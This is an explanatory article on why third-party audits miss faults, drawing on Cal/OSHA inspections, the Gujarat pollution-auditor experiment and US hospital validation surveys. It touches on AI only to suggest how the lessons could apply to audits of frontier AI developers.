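# Why third-party audits miss problems and what makes them more reliable, with lessons for auditing advanced AI

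## What a third-party audit is and where it can fail

A third-party audit is an examination of an organisation, called the auditee, by someone who is neither the auditee nor its customer. The auditor then states a conclusion, for example that a factory meets the fire code or that a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances. Governments, buyers and the public rely on these audits when they decide whether to trust a hospital, an airline or a bank, and some lawmakers now want them for companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). But auditors often pass organisations that turn out to have serious problems.

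A third-party auditor is independent of both the seller and the buyer. Suppose a small salsa company wants a supermarket chain to stock its product. If the company's own staff check the kitchen against a food-safety standard, that is a first-party audit. If the supermarket sends its own people, that is a second-party audit. Large retailers may also require a third-party audit by an independent firm. The University of Idaho's *An Introduction to Third-Party Auditing in a Food-Manufacturing Facility* describes how this requirement can surprise a new food business.

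Professional auditors take much of their vocabulary from two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines a third party as a person or organisation that is independent of the provider of the thing being examined and has no interest in it as a user. Control matters more than employment, so a consultant who runs a company's internal audit under the company's direction is still doing a first-party check. ISO/IEC classes consumer-protection regulators as second parties because they represent users, while the American National Standards Institute's *1st 2nd 3rd party audits explained* counts regulatory agencies among third-party auditors. This broader usage is more practical for studying how reliable outside checks are, since a state inspector neither owns the factory being inspected nor buys from it.

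*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audit systems in fields from finance to nursing homes. It concluded that a third-party audit may work no differently from a first-party one if the auditee picks and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may see, and faces few consequences afterwards.

Audit, inspection, certification and accreditation are also easy to confuse. An inspection examines a particular thing, as when a city inspector checks the wiring of a new house. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards agency NIST, note that an inspection generally supports conclusions only about the items inspected or the batch they came from. An audit in the narrow sense is a systematic check of records and other evidence against requirements set in advance. The salsa maker's auditor, for example, might read months of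 temperature logs to judge whether the company follows its own food-safety plan. Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that an auditee or its product meets a standard. The Energy Star label on a refrigerator depends on such a statement. Accreditation is a formal check of the competence and impartiality of the organizations that do this checking. Before the supermarket trusts the firm that certified the salsa maker, it can ask whether an accreditation body has examined that firm. In ordinary speech "audit" covers inspections too, and the two fail in much the same ways.

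### Why outsiders need an auditor

Outsiders rely on audits because the facts they care about are secret, technical or expensive to check. A shopper, for example, cannot tell by tasting salsa whether the jars reached a safe temperature. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing systems in high-risk industries and scored each on these features, among others. In its example of cybersecurity at nuclear power plants, the auditor needs restricted documents and the skills of an analyst who earns about $122,000 a year. Households near the plant could not do this work themselves, and the plant could not safely give its security plans to everyone who asked.

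The same conditions hold for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Stein and colleagues argue that sensitive information and the cost of verifying a developer's claims are reasons for public bodies to take part directly in the most safety-critical tests. Another difficulty, for nuclear plants as much as for AI, is that people who cannot check the auditee usually cannot check the auditor either.

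### Four steps from a fault to its repair

Suppose that an auditee has a serious fault. Before an audit leads to its repair, four steps must all succeed.

To find a problem, an auditor must first look where it is. An audit's scope is the set of sites, systems, dates and questions it was set up to examine. Its coverage is the share of possible problem locations that the auditor actually examines. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a buyer who wants to know that a coffee pot is electrically safe. Testing only the cord is not enough, because the danger may be in the heating element. NIST, a US government agency, made the same mistake when it regularly tested commercial face-recognition software but did not measure, before 2019, how error rates differed between demographic groups. According to Raji and colleagues, it therefore missed for years that the software was up to 100 times more likely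 to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

The next stage at which an audit can fail is detection. An auditor can look in the right place and still not recognise a fault, or the auditee may have hidden it for the visit. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients perceived the hospitals as cleaner during inspection periods. The inspectors presumably saw better conditions than patients usually did.

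An auditor who detects a fault must then record it as a finding and report it truthfully to someone who can act on it. Auditors have reasons to leave findings out, especially when the auditee chooses and pays them. According to research that Raji and colleagues review, car owners were less likely to return to emissions-testing stations that had given their cars bad results, and stations with more opportunities to sell customers other services were more likely to pass cars that exceeded the limits. Choosing an auditor in the hope of leniency is called auditor shopping. Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat ran an experiment on what changes when plants stop paying their own pollution auditors. Even an honest report can leave the regulator and the public uninformed if only the auditee's managers may read it.

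Last, somebody has to repair the fault. The auditee's statement that the repair is done is called a remediation claim, and it needs checking too. The American Society for Quality's *What Is Auditing?* explains that a separate follow-up visit is expensive, so auditors normally verify corrections at the next scheduled audit. Until then, the remediation claim may be the only evidence that the fault was repaired.

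The chance that an audit leads to a repair is the product of four conditional probabilities:

P(repair) = P(covered) × P(detected, if covered) × P(reported, if detected) × P(corrected, if reported)

With illustrative values of 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, this gives

0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.147

None of the four values looks very bad, yet the audit leads to the repair of only about 15 serious faults in 100. Multiplying the values does not assume that the steps are independent, because each probability applies only to the faults that got through the previous step. The miss rate is the share of the serious faults present that the audit did not report. It depends on the first three steps, and here it is 1 − (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7), or 75.5%.

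Because the result is a product, improving any single step has a limited effect. Perfect detection would raise the result from 0.147 to 0.21, and full coverage would double it to 0.294. If coverage stays at 0.5, half of the faults will remain even if every other step is perfect.

### Deterrence

Counting repairs leaves out the faults that an auditee prevents because it fears exposure. Suppose a reported fault costs the auditee 60 in fines, lost contracts and other losses, while complying with the rules costs 20. With the same numbers as before, the chance that a fault ends up in a report is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.245, so the expected penalty is 0.245 × 60 = 14.7. An auditee that cares only about money does not comply, since 14.7 is less than 20.

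If the auditors report everything they detect, the chance of a report rises to 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 and the expected penalty to 0.35 × 60 = 21. Compliance costs 20, so it is now cheaper, even though the auditors visit no more places and notice no more faults than before. Compliance is cheaper whenever the chance of a report exceeds one in three (20/60). A regulator could get the same result without changing the auditors by raising the penalty above about 82.

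Actual penalties can be far too small for this logic to apply. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*. *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement* (Watson, 2025) puts the average OSHA fine at roughly $5,000. If inspectors visited 1% of workplaces each year and every visit led to an average fine, the expected fine would be about $50 per workplace per year, and few safety measures cost so little. If inspections work under these conditions, the threat of a fine is unlikely to be the only reason.

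### What a pass is worth

Most people who rely on an audit see only that the auditee passed, not the findings. If 20% of 1,000 auditees have a serious fault, and an auditor passes 70% of the faulty ones and 95% of the rest, then 140 of the 900 that pass (about 16%) have a serious fault.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Serious fault | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| No serious fault | 760 | 40 | 800 |
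| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Of the 900 auditees that pass, 140 (15.6%) have a serious fault. The rate across the whole group is 20%, so a pass lowers the estimated risk by less than a quarter. A fail is much more informative, because 60 of the 100 auditees that fail have a serious fault, three times the overall rate. A pass is strong evidence only if the auditor catches most serious faults. If the auditor passed only 10% of the faulty auditees, 20 of the 780 that passed would have a serious fault, or 2.6%.

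Nobody can tell from the auditor's own records which of these situations holds. A 90% pass rate could come from a careful auditor in a well-run industry or a careless one in a dangerous industry. Telling them apart requires a back-check, which is a second, independent inspection of the same thing to test the first inspector. Without back-checks, the miss rate is mostly guesswork. Some proposals for auditing AI would attach a level of assurance to each audit, so that readers know how much checking supports the verdict. For audits in general, ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity does not in itself provide any legal guarantee.

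### Workplace inspections in California

Some of the best evidence that outside checks are still worth having comes from California. Between 1996 and 2006, the state's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Random choice matters because inspectors usually go where accidents have just happened. Injury rates at those workplaces are already high, and they tend to fall after a bad year even without an inspection.

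Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 workplaces that Cal/OSHA had picked at random for inspection with 409 eligible workplaces that had no such inspection. They matched each workplace to one in the same industry and region of the state, choosing the closest in number of employees if there were several candidates. They counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than the logs that employers keep for OSHA. Inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, which can make it look as if an inspection caused injuries.

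After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, relative to the comparison firms. The estimates are imprecise, with published 95% confidence intervals of −0.177 to −0.021 for injuries and −0.513 to −0.083 for costs. These appear to be on a logarithmic scale, in which case they mean falls of roughly 2% to 16% and 8% to 40%. The researchers found no sign that inspections hurt employment, sales, credit ratings or firm survival. Levine (2012) told Congress the same year that the fall in injuries seemed to last at least five years, the longest period the team had studied.

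Levine called the study a randomised controlled trial, which slightly overstates its design. Cal/OSHA picked the inspected firms at random, but the researchers did not have the full list it drew from and had to choose the comparison firms themselves. Reviewers at the US Department of Labor therefore rated the causal evidence as moderate. They also accepted that the two groups had similar levels and trends before the inspections, which makes a large hidden difference between them less likely.

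The same three researchers later studied a federal programme with a real lottery and 13,251 workplaces. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the trial's funder, workplaces that won a place on the inspection list had 3% fewer serious injuries over four years, and those that inspectors visited had 4% fewer. The result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). About a quarter of the workplaces that the lottery passed over in a given year were inspected within the next three years anyway, which makes the comparison less clear. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimated a larger effect of 9% fewer serious injuries over five years, and an adjustment for those later inspections may explain part of the difference. Li and Singleton (2017),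 in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, instead compared workplaces just above and just below the injury rate that put them on OSHA's priority list. They found a fall of about 20%, but noted that most earlier studies had found little or no effect. These inspections seem fairly likely to prevent injuries, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

It is less clear why they do so when fines are so low. Watson suggests that managers often do not know which repairs would save more than they cost, so an inspector who forces such a repair may be helping the firm. Levine likewise mentions the information inspectors provide and the greater attention to safety after a visit. The inspectors also had advantages at the later steps of the chain. They worked for the state, the firms neither chose nor paid them, and they had legal powers to back their findings. A private auditor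 whose client can end the contract is in a weaker position, so the 9.4% figure does not apply to private audits.

The California study also did not measure deterrence. It compared firms after a visit, so it could not capture how the threat of a visit affects other workplaces. The great majority of workplaces see no inspector in a given year, so inspections can affect them only through that threat. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the sites where a visit would prevent the most.

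## Pollution audits in Gujarat, before and after plants stopped paying the auditor

California's safety inspectors worked for the state and had no clients to lose. In the Indian state of Gujarat, private firms audit factories for pollution, and for almost two decades the factories chose these firms and paid them directly. In 2009, four economists and Gujarat's pollution regulator began an experiment with 473 plants, in which about half could no longer choose their auditors or pay them directly. The experiment directly tested how much an auditor's honesty depends on who hires and pays the auditor.

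### The 1996 audit scheme

The audit scheme grew out of a lawsuit that farmers brought against the state government in 1995 for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, a research charity that supported the experiment. The regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, could not keep up with the state's industry. In the mid-1990s it had fewer than 150 technical officers for more than 10,000 plants, according to *Fighting Pollution with Data*, a Harvard teaching case (Pande and Datla, 2016). In December 1996 the Gujarat High Court therefore ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to undergo an outside audit every year. The auditor visited once in each of three seasons, took samples of waste water and chimney gas, and sent the readings to the board with advice on pollution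 control.

The safeguards were strong on paper. Each audit team needed four qualified members and a new certificate from the board every two years, and it could audit no more than 15 plants a year. An auditing firm could not consult for the plants it audited. From 2010, a plant could not keep the same firm for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off auditors who filed false readings. If a plant filed no audit, the board could close it or cut off its water and electricity.

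The prices of these audits suggest that many auditors skipped some of the required sampling and made up the missing numbers. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) estimated in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800 at the time). Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, and both auditors and plant owners said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000. An auditor who took every required sample would have lost about 16,000 rupees on a typical job.

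Pande and Datla interviewed Rakesh Shah, a veteran auditor whose firm charged 80,000 to 150,000 rupees and refused to join bidding wars. Describing auditors who did join them, Shah said, "When I have to keep my fees low, I have to cut corners."

In 2005 a group of dye manufacturers sued to end the audit scheme, arguing that the board never acted on the reports. The board had little faith in the readings and gave most reports only a formal review, although from 2007 it cut off power and water to some plants because of their audit results. In 2010 the High Court kept the scheme and told the board to use the reports.

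### Auditor shopping

Gujarat's scheme let plants shop around for an auditor, which rewards lenient auditors with more business. A lenient audit also costs less to produce, because an auditor who has already agreed with the plant on what the report will contain doesn't need to pay for samples and laboratory tests. The plants with the most to hide had the most to gain from shopping around. Some plants did want accurate work, though, and Shah said his clients came to him for that reason.

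Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because the bank or company that issued a bond usually paid the agency that rated it. Duflo and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang (2011) on securities backed by pools of debt. Within a single agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the size of the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to upfront payment, which presumably made it harder for an issuer to withhold the fee over a poor rating, but issuers could still choose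 who rated them.

Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every audit market they knew of, the auditee hired the auditor directly. The same conflict of interest can arise when a frontier developer pays an outside firm to evaluate its models.

### What the experiment changed

The 473 plants were all the eligible plants the researchers could identify around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. A lottery put 233 of them under new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audit years, and the other 240 stayed under the old rules.

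Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained, from a central pool of money the researchers had raised for the study. This was 21,000 rupees more than the old average, but the researchers estimated that doing the work properly also cost about 26,000 rupees more, so the typical auditor did not get a windfall.

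Staff from engineering colleges then back-checked a random 20% of the readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same places in the plant, a median of 10 days after the auditor's visit. The auditors knew that one reading in five would be checked, but the college staff arrived unannounced. The colleges did their own audits only at a separate, more polluting class of plants, so they did not compete for clients with the firms they were checking. US health regulators also back-check some of their inspectors.

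At the start of the second year, the researchers also began to pay auditors according to their accuracy. They first calculated a gap for each pollutant:

gap = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of the back-check readings

The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, and dividing by it puts different pollutants on one scale. The researchers averaged the gaps for six water measures, did the same for three air pollutants, and took the midpoint of the two averages as the auditor's score:

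score = (average water gap + average air gap) ÷ 2

Suppose an auditor's water readings averaged 0.5 standard deviations below the back-checks and the air readings averaged 0.1 below. The score would be (−0.5 − 0.1) ÷ 2 = −0.3, where zero is a perfect match. Because the gaps keep their plus or minus sign, random measurement errors tend to cancel out, and consistent underreporting still shows in the score.

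| Auditors, ranked by accuracy | Share of auditors | Pay per audit (rupees) | Contribution to the average (rupees) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Most accurate half | 50% | 52,500 | 26,250 |
| Next quarter | 25% | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Least accurate quarter | 25% | 35,000 | 8,750 |
| All auditors | 100% | | 45,000 |

If each group did its proportional share of the audits, the average payment stayed at 45,000 rupees and the bonus added nothing to the total cost. An auditor in the top half earned 17,500 rupees more per audit than one in the bottom quarter.

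### What the back-checks found

To measure how honest ordinary audits were, the researchers also needed true readings from plants under the old rules. Late in the second year they sent the same colleges to a sample of those plants. They did not warn the auditors, pass the results to the board or use them to set anyone's pay.

The readings for suspended particulate matter, a mixture of small particles and droplets in chimney gas, were especially suspicious. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, with 73% of all plants in the narrow band between 75% and 100% of it. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that band and 59% over the limit.

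The back-checks did not cluster just below the limit, as they would have if plants had been aiming for it to save money on cleaning equipment. The colleges also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. An auditor who invents a reading only needs one that passes, and has no reason to find out whether a plant is exceptionally clean.

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The table compares this with the results under the new rules, using approximate figures derived from the researchers' estimates.

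| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---:|---:|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| False passes, as a share of all readings | 29% | 5% |
| Miss rate (false passes as a share of readings truly over the limit) | 65% | 14% |

False passes fell by about 80%. These are net figures, in which a clean reading that an auditor wrongly failed would cancel out a dirty one wrongly passed, so the true miss rates may be somewhat higher. The new rules did not end the cheating. For particulate matter, 39% of the auditors' readings were still in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

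### The same auditor under both systems

The researchers could test whether the new rules had simply attracted more honest firms, because 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems in the second year. These firms audited some plants that had hired them and others that the researchers had assigned to them.

On average, the same audit firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at the assigned plants than at the other plants it audited. This gap is slightly larger than the 15 points found across all firms, so differences in which firms took part cannot explain the result. A firm's skill, equipment, professional standards and any extra income it has earned are the same at every plant it visits, but the incentives attached to each job differed. A stricter test, which used only readings with a matching back-check, found an effect in the same direction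 but had too little data to rule out chance (p = 0.12).

The same audit firms reported accurately at one plant and falsely at another in the same season. They already knew how to measure pollution, and more training or a longer code of ethics would probably have done little to improve their reports.

### Whether plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, survey teams measured pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had filed no audit. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic pollution in waste water, one standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose waste got no further treatment. A difference of 0.21 standard deviations would therefore be about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with a legal limit of 30.

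The average drop in pollution came mostly from water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations, an estimate only just distinguishable from chance. The change in air pollution was close to zero. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research centre that helped run the trial, reports that the new rules cut emissions of air and water pollutants by 28%, but the evidence for air is weak. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules also account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated fall in pollution shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

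The share of readings within the limit barely rose. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the board's penalties are a plausible reason. When its own inspectors found a plant up to 1.5 times over the limit, fewer than 10% of the board's actions were closure warnings or utility cut-offs. For plants more than 10 times over, the share was above 70%. An honest report therefore adds very little to the expected penalty for a plant that would only get a letter, but a lot for one that faces closure.

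Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300. They called these estimates far from definitive because the figures depend on strong assumptions about pollution's harm and leave out some of the plants' costs of reducing pollution.

### How far the result carries

The lottery makes it likely that the reform caused these changes, but its four parts were introduced together, and there were too few plants to test each part separately.

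Duflo and colleagues argue that each part would be weak without the others. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money or hand some of it back to the plant. Back-checks do little while plants choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in business. Random assignment does not help if the fee is too low to pay for the samples.

This is economic reasoning that the experiment did not test, although some of the data hint at what individual parts of the new rules did. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, after declining through the first year. Auditors who had recently had a back-check also became more accurate at plants under the old rules, where the plant still chose and paid them. That suggests back-checks may have some effect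 even without random assignment. But many of these auditors also worked under the new rules, so they may have feared losing that work.

A larger gap in the evidence is that about 30% of the plants filed no audit in a given year, even though the board could have closed them for it. Some disputed that the scheme applied to them, some had shut down, and others risked closure. The figures on honest reporting therefore describe only the plants that filed. The researchers adjusted for the known differences between filers and non-filers and still found a large fall in false passes. They could not adjust for differences they had no data on, and the worst polluters have the strongest reason not to file. The new rules did not raise the filing rate. The pollution estimate does not have this problem, because the final survey included non-filers.

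Auditors in both groups also arranged their visits in advance, which gave plants time to switch on their filters or run their boilers more gently. Some of the gap between audits and back-checks could therefore come from plants being cleaner on the day of the audit. This is unlikely to explain much of the gap, because plants under the new rules had the same warning and their gap was only about a fifth as large. But the reform kept advance notice, so plants could still hide pollution from an honest auditor.

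Gujarat's board was also unusually willing to punish. In the year before the trial, it had at least once cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants. Where a regulator rarely acts, more accurate reports may not lead to cleaner plants. The trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might start to collude with auditors over a longer period. Pollution is also fairly easy to re-measure a week or two later. A financial auditor needs much longer to learn a client's books, so the researchers suggest that financial audit assignments might have to last more than a year.

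### Doubling the number of inspections

The board also sends its own inspectors to plants, and the obvious alternative to reforming the private auditors was to send more inspectors. In an experiment run in Gujarat alongside the audit experiment, the same four economists doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). Compliance rose only slightly.

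The researchers blame poor targeting. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it suspected most. Half of all plants got fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might get ten. Duflo and colleagues fitted a mathematical model of the board's and the plants' behaviour to the data and used it to simulate other policies. In the simulations, inspections the board chose itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The board's penalties also support this explanation, since inspecting a plant slightly over the limit seldom leads to a sanction that costs more than cleaning up.

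The factor of three comes from a model, so it is less certain than the finding that extra random visits did little. It fits Johnson and colleagues' estimates for targeting US safety inspections. California's random inspections were more successful than Gujarat's extra visits, perhaps because Cal/OSHA made them only in dangerous industries.

Random choice worked well in one of the Gujarat experiments and poorly in the other. Assigning auditors by lottery prevents plants from picking lenient firms, but using a lottery to decide which plants to visit wastes what the regulator knows about where the pollution is. Even so, the researchers found that Gujarat's regulator had poor information on plants' pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Honest audit reports are one way to get that information.

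### What Gujarat adopted

The board's leaders approved a reformed audit scheme in 2012. The changes needed the High Court's consent because the court had created the original scheme, and they took effect only in January 2015. Software now assigns auditors to plants at random across the state. Plants still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price they cannot negotiate.

The 2012 plan also included back-checks by academic experts. According to 3ie, the board had not introduced them by 2019, and its own officials were reviewing the reports without returning to the plants to repeat the measurements. A former official told 3ie that the board had taken up only the suggestions that were "practicable". Without back-checks, the board also has no measure of accuracy on which to base a bonus.

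As of 2019, Gujarat's 2015 reform included only part of what the experiment had tested, although J-PAL describes it as a state-wide expansion. By the researchers' reasoning, an auditor with a fixed fee can still skip the sampling or accept a side payment if there is no risk of a back-check. The 80% fall in false passes came from the full package, so it does not show that the version Gujarat adopted works as well.

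The pollution boards of two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the Gujarat model but made no changes. Neither state had third-party auditors to build on, and as of 2019 their plants certified their own compliance.

Members of the research team have since tested other ways to collect and use pollution data. In Surat, they studied 344 plants that were installing sensors to send live readings to the regulator, and randomly assigned half of them to a market for pollution permits. According to J-PAL, plants in the market cut their emissions by 20% to 30% relative to the rest. Since both groups were in the sensor programme, the reduction seems to come more from the permit market than from the monitoring. In the state of Maharashtra, the team is testing public star ratings based on government measurements of chimney emissions. Early results suggest that rated plants are more likely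 to receive a legally actionable notice from the regulator. Neither trial changed who chose or paid an auditor, so they do not show whether the result of the 2013 study would hold elsewhere.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has issued national rules for environmental audits. They require auditors to be assigned at random and bar them from having a financial interest in the projects they examine. But an auditor's duties under the rules also include audits assigned by a project's owner, and the rules don't explain how this fits with random assignment. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a commentary by two law students, says that nobody has to publish the audit reports. The rules leave the size of the audit fee, and how it reaches the auditor, to later government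 guidelines.

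## Hospital and nursing home inspections in the United States, checked by a second look

Most American hospitals choose and pay the private organisation that inspects them, as factories in Gujarat once chose and paid their pollution auditors. For decades, state inspectors also re-examined a sample of these hospitals soon after the private inspection. Comparing the two inspections helps estimate how often private inspectors miss serious faults. In fiscal year 2019, the last full year before the pandemic interrupted the programme, private inspectors missed at least one serious fault at 42 of the 48 hospitals where state inspectors found any.

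### Private inspectors for a public programme

A hospital that wants payment from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, must meet federal health and safety rules. A state agency can check that it does, or the hospital can hire a private accreditor approved by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. CMS then "deems" the accredited hospital to meet the rules, and the state stops inspecting it routinely. Nine in ten hospitals use a private accreditor, according to Healthcare Dive, and the accreditors visit about every three years.

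The Joint Commission is the dominant accreditor. Congress wrote the Commission's role into law when creating Medicare in 1965, which left CMS with less power over the Commission than over its competitors. *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, urged Congress to end this special status, which it did in 2008.

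Accreditors depend on fees from the hospitals they inspect. In its new rules, *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (June 2026), CMS explains its concerns about accreditors and observes that an accreditor's board members are often senior managers of hospitals it inspects.

State inspectors made the second visit, called a validation survey or re-survey, within 60 days of the accreditor's. They inspected the whole hospital without knowing what the accreditor had found. In fiscal year 2019 they re-surveyed 99 of the 3,332 accredited hospitals, or 3%. CMS calls a breach a condition-level deficiency if it substantially limits a hospital's capacity to give adequate care or endangers patients. If inspectors found one, CMS withdrew the hospital's deemed status and put it under state supervision until it complied. The accreditor's fee did not depend on the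 result, unlike in Gujarat, where the researchers tied auditors' pay to the results of back-checks.

### The disparity rate

CMS sums up the re-surveys in a figure it calls the disparity rate:

disparity rate = re-surveys where the accreditor missed at least one serious fault ÷ all re-surveys

The table gives the results for ordinary hospitals from CMS's *FY 2020 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2021). The last row is calculated from the same data.

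| Fiscal year | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hospitals re-surveyed | 95 | 107 | 99 |
| Hospitals where the state found serious faults | 47 | 57 | 48 |
| Hospitals where the accreditor missed at least one | 43 | 50 | 42 |
| Official disparity rate | 45% | 47% | 42% |
| Misses as a share of hospitals with serious faults | 91.5% | 87.7% | 87.5% |

The official disparity rate divides by all re-surveys, including those of hospitals where the state found nothing serious. Suppose the state re-surveys 100 hospitals and finds serious faults at 40 of them, and the accreditor had caught the faults at 5 of those 40. The disparity rate is 35 ÷ 100, or 35%, but the miss rate is 35 ÷ 40, or 87.5%. An accreditor that never found anything would have a disparity rate of 40%, so 35% is close to the worst possible. In 2019 the worst possible disparity rate was 48%, and the accreditors' actual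 rate was 42%.

The formula also distorts comparisons. In 2019, state inspectors re-surveyed 84 agencies that send nurses to patients' homes and found serious faults at 8. The accreditors had missed something at 7 of those 8, which is again 87.5%. But the agencies' disparity rate was only 8%, which makes their accreditors look five times as good as the hospitals'. CMS attributes the low rate to the small number of agencies with serious faults.

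Two hospital accreditors differ in the same way. Over the three years, the Joint Commission had a disparity rate of 43%, and DNV GL, a smaller rival, had a rate of 29%. The Commission missed serious faults at 103 of 119 faulty hospitals (87%), and DNV GL missed them at 12 of 13 (92%). DNV GL's sample is too small to rank the two, but its disparity rate is lower because a smaller share of its sampled hospitals were faulty. A hospital manager or patient who compared only the official rates would probably think DNV GL was the more thorough inspector. GAO recommended in 2004 that CMS change how it measured disparity, yet the 2019 figures still divide by every re-survey.

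The 87.5% figure counts hospitals rather than individual faults, so a hospital counts as a miss even if the accreditor found four of its five serious faults. Some of the Joint Commission's 2019 results can be counted by fault. State inspectors cited 15 serious breaches of the infection-control rules, and the Commission had missed 10 of them. It had also missed 10 of the 16 serious breaches they cited for patients' rights. Its miss rate across the two areas was about 65%. CMS chose these areas because they contributed most to the Commission's health and safety disparity, so the rate may not hold for other kinds of fault.

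### What can change in 60 days

Accreditors say the comparison is unfair because a hospital can change between the two visits. Most commenters who discussed the re-surveys in response to the draft of the 2026 rules wanted CMS to phase them out or drop them. They argued that a re-survey measures the hospital on a different day and does not account for repairs made right after the accreditor leaves.

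Repairs made between the two inspections could greatly inflate the accreditor's apparent miss rate. Suppose 60 hospitals have serious faults when the accreditor visits, and it catches the faults at 25. If 20 of those 25 make repairs before the state arrives, the state finds 40 faulty hospitals, of which the accreditor caught 5. The miss rate appears to be 87.5%, but the accreditor actually missed 35 of 60, or 58%, because the count leaves out the 20 repaired hospitals. Faults that appear after the accreditor's visit also raise the rate, though CMS's definition is meant to exclude them by counting a miss only where it is reasonable to conclude that the fault was already there.

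Such changes are a less convincing explanation for faults in the building itself, since a ward without proper fire protection probably lacked it two months earlier too. Across the three years, accreditors missed serious faults in the physical environment at 27% of the re-surveyed hospitals, as often as they missed serious faults in other areas of health and safety. CMS cautions that a high disparity rate does not necessarily mean that an accreditor has performed badly. The true miss rate for hospitals is probably below 87.5%, but hospitals would have to have made many quick repairs for it to be low enough to reassure most patients.

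State inspectors miss faults too, which biases the estimate in the other direction, because a fault that neither team notices doesn't appear in the data. Both teams are most likely to miss faults that staff can correct for the few days inspectors are in the building.

### Fewer deaths during inspection weeks

*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examined whether hospitals treat patients differently during an inspection. It used Medicare records from 1,984 hospitals that the Joint Commission inspected between 2008 and 2012. The study compared about 245,000 admissions during inspection weeks with about 1.46 million in the three weeks before and the three weeks after. Hospitals know roughly when an inspection is due but not the exact week, so patients who arrive that week should be much like those who arrive shortly before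 or after.

Of the patients admitted during an inspection, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the surrounding weeks. The death rate went back up once the inspectors had left. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the rate during inspections was 0.12 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), or about one fewer death per 830 admissions. In major teaching hospitals, the adjusted rate was 0.38 points lower (0.03 to 0.74), or about one fewer death per 260 admissions.

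The two groups of patients had similar illnesses and procedures, and admissions did not fall during inspections, so it is unlikely that hospitals simply turned away the sickest patients. However, both confidence intervals come close to zero, and the researchers found no clear change in other measures such as hospital infections. They could not identify what the staff did differently. It is plausible that staff paid closer attention to patients, or that they postponed meetings and other distractions.

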